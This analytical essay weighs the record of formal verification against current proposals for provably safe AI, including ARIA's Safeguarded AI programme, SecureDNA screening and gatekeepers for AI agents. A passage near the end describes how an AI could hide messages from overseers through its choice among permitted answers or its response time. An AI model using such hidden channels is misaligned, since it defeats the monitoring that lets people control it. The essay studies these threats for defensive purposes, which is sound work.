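*Safeguarded AI* weakened the guarantee it required before the main work began. In a later revision, Dalrymple (2024) widened the machine-learning area from proved bounds to include estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. He placed the new range at verifier levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is just below the levels he and his colleagues had called strong, because it sets no limit on the error after any finite amount of computation.

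In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for the machine-learning phase. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, and work under strict security until the end of 2027. It would need pledges of at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA had already paid a few teams to prepare proposals.

In November, after the deadline for proposals, ARIA cancelled the phase. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team. He believed the money would do more good if spent on tools that any AI could use.

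ARIA next dropped the second phase of physical applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* gives a different reason this time. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That made sense while developers might still withhold high-risk models from the public, but ARIA concluded that events had falsified this hypothesis. Existing first-phase projects continued, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

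None of these reasons is a failed proof. But the programme would have used the cancelled work to test its most disputed claims: that a learned controller can have a proved safety bound, outperform ordinary controllers and be sold to a customer.

Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. Kathleen Fisher, the former head of HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive. Her predecessor had already approved cancelling the machine-learning phase.

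### Cybersecurity first

In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had moved to tools. She also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This gives up much of the original strategy, because a gatekeeper was supposed to control what powerful AI does, whereas secure software limits the damage when someone else's AI attacks.

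The new tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. They would store models and proofs in a form that machines can search, and would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, which still have to be trusted. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and asks whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof is valid whatever the motives of the AI that found it, as Tegmark and Omohundro had stressed, but people also need honest help in writing the model.

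Formal proof is better suited to cybersecurity than to power grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that attacks sent "through wires" can exploit only what the code and hardware do, which engineers can in principle describe completely. The call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or measure a chip's physical emissions. It cites an estimate that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost would remain even if the programme succeeded completely.

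The projects run in eight-week cycles until November 2027. "Blue teams" spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "red team" spends a week attacking it, and the blue teams use the last week to study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA included red teams because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use.

The call planned for three to six blue teams and one red team. ARIA has since funded eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October 2026. The first cycle was due to end that week, but ARIA has not yet announced a verified component or the result of an attack on one.

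A gatekeeper that lets a powerful, general AI take only actions proved safe is *not delivered*. The promised demonstration on a power grid or a similar physical system is also *not delivered*, and ARIA no longer plans the phase that was to produce it. The DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens is *not delivered* either, although present methods can probably prove that a synthesiser obeys a rule about a fixed list. The cybersecurity projects are too new to grade. If one of their components enters regular service with its proof still valid, it will count as *in use*, but for the purpose HACMS pursued rather than for controlling advanced AI.

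## Whether the record counts against provable safety

A rule that a DNA synthesiser must make nothing on a fixed list differs by only one term from a rule that it must make nothing harmful:

□ (synthesise(s) → ¬harmful(s))

A program can check a molecule against a list by comparing letters. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harm, which depends on what the molecule does in people, animals and crops. Whether the record of the 2010s counts against the current programmes depends largely on which of these kinds of requirement they need.

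Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against them in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* made a shorter one. Hatfield-Dodds has maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates over-claim. Combined with the record of the 2010s, the two critics' arguments come to four premises:

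1. The guarantees of the 2010s were about models, not about the world.
2. They did not reach components whose task nobody could specify.
3. Current proposals need to overcome both limits, in harder domains and against adversaries.
4. Nothing has changed enough to expect a different outcome.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered both men with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She claimed only that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it was certain to work.

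### A model can be accurate without being exact

Dickson's central point was that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example was the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had obtained a guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely.

The premise is true, since a formal guarantee is by definition about a model. The dispute is over how much this matters. Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without anyone knowing the exact temperature. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, and it does not need the complete data about initial conditions that Dickson thought would be impossible to collect.

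Bounding the model's error worked for Platzer and Quesel's trains, where the error was a number with a plausible limit. It did not work for the taxiing Cessna, because nobody could show that the image generator covered everything a camera might see. Ammann's own example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, has the same weakness. The simulation used three extra springs to represent the contact between soft rubber and ball. The robot beat most human players, but it could do so even if the simulation was often wrong, and Ammann acknowledged that the simulation had no certified limit on its error.

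A sound model is achievable for the list requirement. It has to include the control program and the processor, and it can allow any customer to order any sequence at any time. The main physical assumption is that the machine makes only what the program specifies.

For the harm requirement, the model would have to include every way a molecule could hurt someone. Dickson argued that even predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body for years. Ammann proposed a much smaller model. She wrote that to guarantee a virus will not infect people, it is enough to pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. Each check covers a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant ones, there would be 30,000 pairs to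 check.

This shows how over-approximation can shrink a problem. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, a trade-off Ammann accepted. But it replaces "harmful" with "able to enter human cells", so a virus that destroys wheat would pass. It must also never miss a real interaction, since one miss could let a dangerous virus through. Ammann said her wider plan for biological defence was too hard for current capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly noted that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

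Her other defence was to monitor the system as it runs and switch to a cautious backup when observations don't match the model. Hatfield-Dodds liked monitoring but thought it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is too harsh, because a guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can test them, as ModelPlex does.

The main difficulty is timing. On the wet road, the monitor might detect the problem only when it was too late to stop. A DNA company could catch a faulty machine by sequencing a sample of each product before shipping it and destroying any batch that did not match the order. But this check would not flag a harmful molecule that matched its order, and once people fell ill, there would be no equivalent of switching to a backup controller.

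### A real list of dangerous sequences

SecureDNA, a screening system launched in late 2022, lets laboratories check DNA orders against a database of hazards while keeping both secret. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found rigorous proofs for the system's abstract cryptography but not for the protocols in use. The published proofs also left out the goal closest to the list requirement, that the laboratory receives a valid answer about whether its order is in the database.

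The researchers had to work out the protocols partly from the source code. They then used a tool that finds every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network. They found that the protocols never identified the laboratory to the servers. An attacker who got a laboratory to connect to a corrupted server could therefore pose as that laboratory and evade the query limit. The researchers built a working version of this attack.

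They also found that the system could not detect whether someone had altered the database's answers inside an encrypted connection. An attacker could have swapped one answer for another if a laboratory reconnected in the same session, though the existing software did not allow this.

SecureDNA is good evidence for the premise that proofs are about models, because the deployed system had an authentication flaw despite a valid proof about its mathematics. It is also evidence that engineers can narrow the gap between model and system. Researchers found the flaw using a more complete model and verified a repair, which version 1.1.0 of the software adopted.

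No such repair can make the list complete, because dangerous sequences have too many working variants to list individually. SecureDNA's entries can be as short as 30 DNA letters. A 30-letter sequence has 90 variants with one letter changed and 113,625 with up to three changed. Not all of these would still be dangerous, but somebody has to decide which to include. SecureDNA lists a selection and changes it periodically, so that attackers cannot easily learn which variants are missing.

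### Checking the output instead of the network

The methods of the 2010s could not show that a neural network recognises pedestrians in camera images, because nobody could write the specification. Hatfield-Dodds added that a modern network's parameters are "completely intractable to reason about", even in a model with only a few billion. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that her approach tries to prove things about a large network's proposed actions, not about the network itself.

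The record offers some support for this. Black-box Simplex kept 15 simulated F-16s apart without any proof about the networks flying them, and Arya and colleagues caught bad controllers without trusting the language model that wrote them. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It proves limits on which actions the software around a model will carry out, whatever the model proposes.

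That guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified boundary, and the rule refers only to things the boundary can see, such as the type of action and its details. The theorem is about an abstract machine, not the Python program that runs. The paper also describes how a specification could pass every check and still leave the system unprotected, because part of the safety rule was satisfied only vacuously.

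Among the 38 studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed, run-time monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

A gatekeeper also needs input it can interpret. In traffic, it may need its own camera network, which would again require specifying what counts as a pedestrian. The synthesiser is a much easier case because each order arrives as a string of letters. The premise about tasks that can't be specified therefore hardly affects the list requirement.

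The record does affect the harm requirement. The AI that designs a molecule no longer needs a proof, but the gatekeeper needs a definition of harm. Hatfield-Dodds said that advocates of the three-part framework had left the problem unsolved and only "moved it around a bit", and he was right on this point. He called Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA machines "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

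Omohundro replied under Ammann's essay that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. They assumed that something like a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and that the machine would refuse all others. Their 2023 paper is less clear on this point, since it also required designs to be "provably safe for humans".

The approved list is still the best way to connect the two requirements. It treats everything unapproved as possibly harmful, so it is a sound over-approximation of harm as long as the board makes no mistakes. The machine only has to compare letters. But a laboratory that wants a new sequence must wait for the board, even if it is working on an urgent vaccine. The board must also consider combinations, since two harmless pieces could form something dangerous when joined.

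*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. If no finite set of rules can approve every safe program, a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. These rejections make the gatekeeper less useful but don't make it less safe.

### Needing a proof and having one

The current programmes face adversaries that a train controller did not. In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro repeated that such adversaries make proof more necessary, because powerful AI systems will probably exploit every weakness.

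Even if he is right, this shows only that people need such proofs, not that anyone can produce them.

Adversaries also make it harder to justify a proof's assumptions. Suppose one disguised variant in a million gets past a DNA screen. An honest customer would almost never order one by accident. An attacker limited to 1,000 trial orders a day would need nearly three years on average to find one, but an attacker who evaded that limit and submitted 1,000 a second would need about 17 minutes. A flaw in SecureDNA's query limits therefore matters even if the list itself is sound.

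An AI could also hide a message in its choice among permitted answers. If 1,024 vaccine designs all passed the gatekeeper, the choice among them could carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggested requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. However, few design problems have a single correct answer, and one reader pointed out that an AI could also signal through its response time. Ammann's weaker alternative was to limit the information in the choice.

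Proof has held up best against adversaries who can attack only through software. The HACMS attackers could run any code inside the Linux partition and still could not reach the flight controls. Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Omohundro acknowledged that defending against them requires device models and proofs that go beyond today's common practice.

Dickson asked how anyone would know that a machine was the one described in the proof, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. In response, Ammann proposed tying the proof to the machine cryptographically and building tamper-resistant hardware, though people would then have to trust the hardware. These measures would not cover machines outside the scheme, which an attacker could use even if every licensed machine met the list requirement. Sherman and colleagues noted that someone could avoid SecureDNA by buying a synthesiser for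 less than $50,000 or by using a laboratory that does not screen.

Hatfield-Dodds objected most strongly that advocates focus on well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but talk about rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss why it matters. Ammann had been fairly open about the limits. She excluded chatbots, systems dominated by chaotic dynamics, and problems that depend on what particular people do. She thought electricity grids, supply chains and research processes were better candidates, and that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of ground. One reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. The answer matters because companies will have a strong incentive to use unverified AI for the rest.

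Tegmark and Omohundro would restrict AI to solving specified problems, without goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds considered this restriction unstable because anyone could write a simple loop that asks such a tool for the best action and has a robot carry it out. A gatekeeper would then have to guard every machine the AI could reach.

The premise about harder domains and adversaries is therefore correct for a gatekeeper around general AI, but much weaker for the cybersecurity projects ARIA has since turned to, where engineers can describe most of the relevant world exactly.

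### What AI has changed

Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but he argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing the model and the specification. He thought that major help with those would come only from superintelligence, which would arrive too late. Ammann expected useful help much sooner. She thought an AI assistant could suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences that reveal mistakes. She did not want AI to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or hostile assistant could then introduce errors that nobody noticed.

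In less than a year and a half, proving properties of software became something AI can do on a large scale, so the claim that nothing has changed is false for proofs. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) includes results for OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the Verina benchmark. It wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and sound, complete specifications for 51.0%, but successful proofs for only 3.6%. By November, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI systems given a human-written specification produced both the code and a proof for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. In March 2026, *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk whose abstract warned that the techniques behind AI's most impressive mathematical proofs did not transfer directly to software. Seven months later, Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing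 libraries.

Progress on specifications is harder to judge. As the translation tests showed, AI still gets some formulas wrong. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 essay about defending software against AI-driven attacks, argues that much of what existing software is supposed to do is scattered through old emails, bug reports and tweets, where an AI agent may not find it.

Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher, replied that this would matter less in the long run. If engineers wanted to replace one control program in a nuclear power plant and nobody remembered its exact requirements, he would have AI redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. This would remove the need for many specifications of internal parts, but "safely" would still need a definition. Similarly, an AI could redesign every part of a DNA synthesiser without learning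 what counts as harmful.

Specifications can be wrong even when a published standard defines exactly what they should contain. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes errors in an encryption library. Its account is one side of a bitter dispute, and CE Labs had said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. According to that account, the formal specification of one operation rounded numbers incorrectly, so that in one setting an input of 0 produced 832 instead of 0. The program itself was correct, and nobody noticed the mismatch because the tools had been set to accept the relevant proofs without checking them.

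Making proofs easier to produce would help in a case like this, because an attempt to prove that the correct program met the incorrect specification should have failed. It would not help if the program and the specification contained the same mistake.

AI has helped least with the difficulty of modelling the physical world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) concludes that models learned from data "move the burden of empirical validation rather than removing it", which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. Suppose an AI wrote a model of how viruses enter human cells, and the model correctly flagged all 300 known viruses in a test. By the kind of calculation RAND used for driverless cars, this would show with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than about one virus in 100. That result would apply only to viruses like those in the test, and an attacker would look for a different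 kind.

AI also helps attackers. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using a frontier model to search five verification tools for errors that could let them accept something false, and reports confirmed errors of this kind in four. The four include Rocq, which checked Claude's proofs about the libraries, and Z3, one of the programs KeYmaera X uses for arithmetic.

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the main paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA and others would test it. That answer was reasonable then but is less persuasive now, because ARIA has cancelled the part of its programme that would have tested the approach most directly.

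### Is the comparison fair?

Researchers in the 2010s worked in small groups, did much of their proof work by hand and seldom promised certainty, so it would be unfair to count every method that wasn't used outside the laboratory as a technical failure.

Cost explains part of the slow adoption, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes. The shortage of skilled labour also affected which tools researchers built. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that researchers favoured problems a computer could settle automatically and avoided proofs that might take a doctoral student more than a year. If AI now supplies the labour, some methods that were impractical in 2015 may become practical without any new theory.

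Omohundro blamed professional attitudes too. He wrote that a 1979 paper by three leading computer scientists arguing against formal methods had set computer science back by decades. The paper may have discouraged some researchers, but this is a lot to blame on one article, especially when proofs took so much effort.

Weak demand probably mattered more. Most companies that Weyns and colleagues surveyed relied on testing, and aviation regulators do not generally require formal proofs about neural networks. Sherman and colleagues knew of no law that required anyone to screen DNA orders, so a company that bought a proved screening system would have had extra costs and little commercial reward. This weakens Dickson's argument that proofs about physical machines would be so valuable that examples would already exist if they were practical. Such proofs can be valuable to the public without being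 profitable for the company that pays for them.

Besides cost and demand, formal guarantees depended on whether engineers could write an exact specification and an adequate model. Makers of driverless cars would have had strong reason to buy a proof that their cars recognise pedestrians, and they had plenty of money to spend on safety. No one could sell them that proof because no one could state what it should prove. Airbus and Facebook had problems that engineers could specify and model, and they used formal analysis to rule out certain software errors while the tools were still expensive.

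It would also be wrong to reject the current programmes for failing to promise certainty. Dickson accused their advocates of seeking failure rates of 0%. Ammann answered that a proof can instead establish a limit, for example that the chance of a part overheating is at most 1%. Many researchers in the 2010s already proved such limits. But someone still has to justify the probabilities in the model, and nobody can yet do that for all the ways a new molecule might cause harm.

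The record therefore gives strong reason to doubt that anyone can prove a synthesiser will never make anything harmful, but hardly any reason to doubt that they can prove it obeys a list. Most of the narrower goals in the current programmes are closer to proving that a system obeys a list. Proving that general AI is safe to use in the open world would require something much closer to a definition of harm.

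### What would settle the argument

Each premise could turn out to be wrong, and the evidence needed is fairly specific:

| Premise | What would count against it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees hold only of models | Monitors on a physical system with a proved safety limit record years of operation in varied conditions, and the model's assumptions hold throughout | Monitors keep detecting events that the model ruled out |
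| Proof cannot reach tasks nobody can specify | A gatekeeper makes a powerful AI useful in open surroundings without relying on a trained network to recognise danger | Every useful gatekeeper for such surroundings turns out to need one |
| Adversaries and harder domains put proof out of reach | A verified physical device survives open attack by experts who can handle it | Experts repeatedly defeat verified devices by means the model left out |
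| Nothing has changed enough | An AI-written model of a physical or biological process makes no unsafe errors on cases chosen by hostile testers | Cheap proofs spread through ordinary software for years, but no product relies on one about physical behaviour |

Hatfield-Dodds has bet on a small version of the test with physical devices. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) led to a discussion of whether anyone could build a mechanical lock that was provably impossible to pick. He staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000. He wins if nobody has produced a formally verified design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. He also wins if someone does but an expert picks the lock by the end of 2027.

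A lock is a good choice because it is small and physical, its purpose is clear, and many skilled people would enjoy attacking it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a verified design. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]'s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of a lock promoted as unpickable, but that lock had no formal proof, so its failure is not evidence about verified ones. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be better evidence of how few people want to verify a lock than of whether it is possible. Anyone who tries will need to define "picking" exactly, which one participant in the discussion expected to be a large part of the work.
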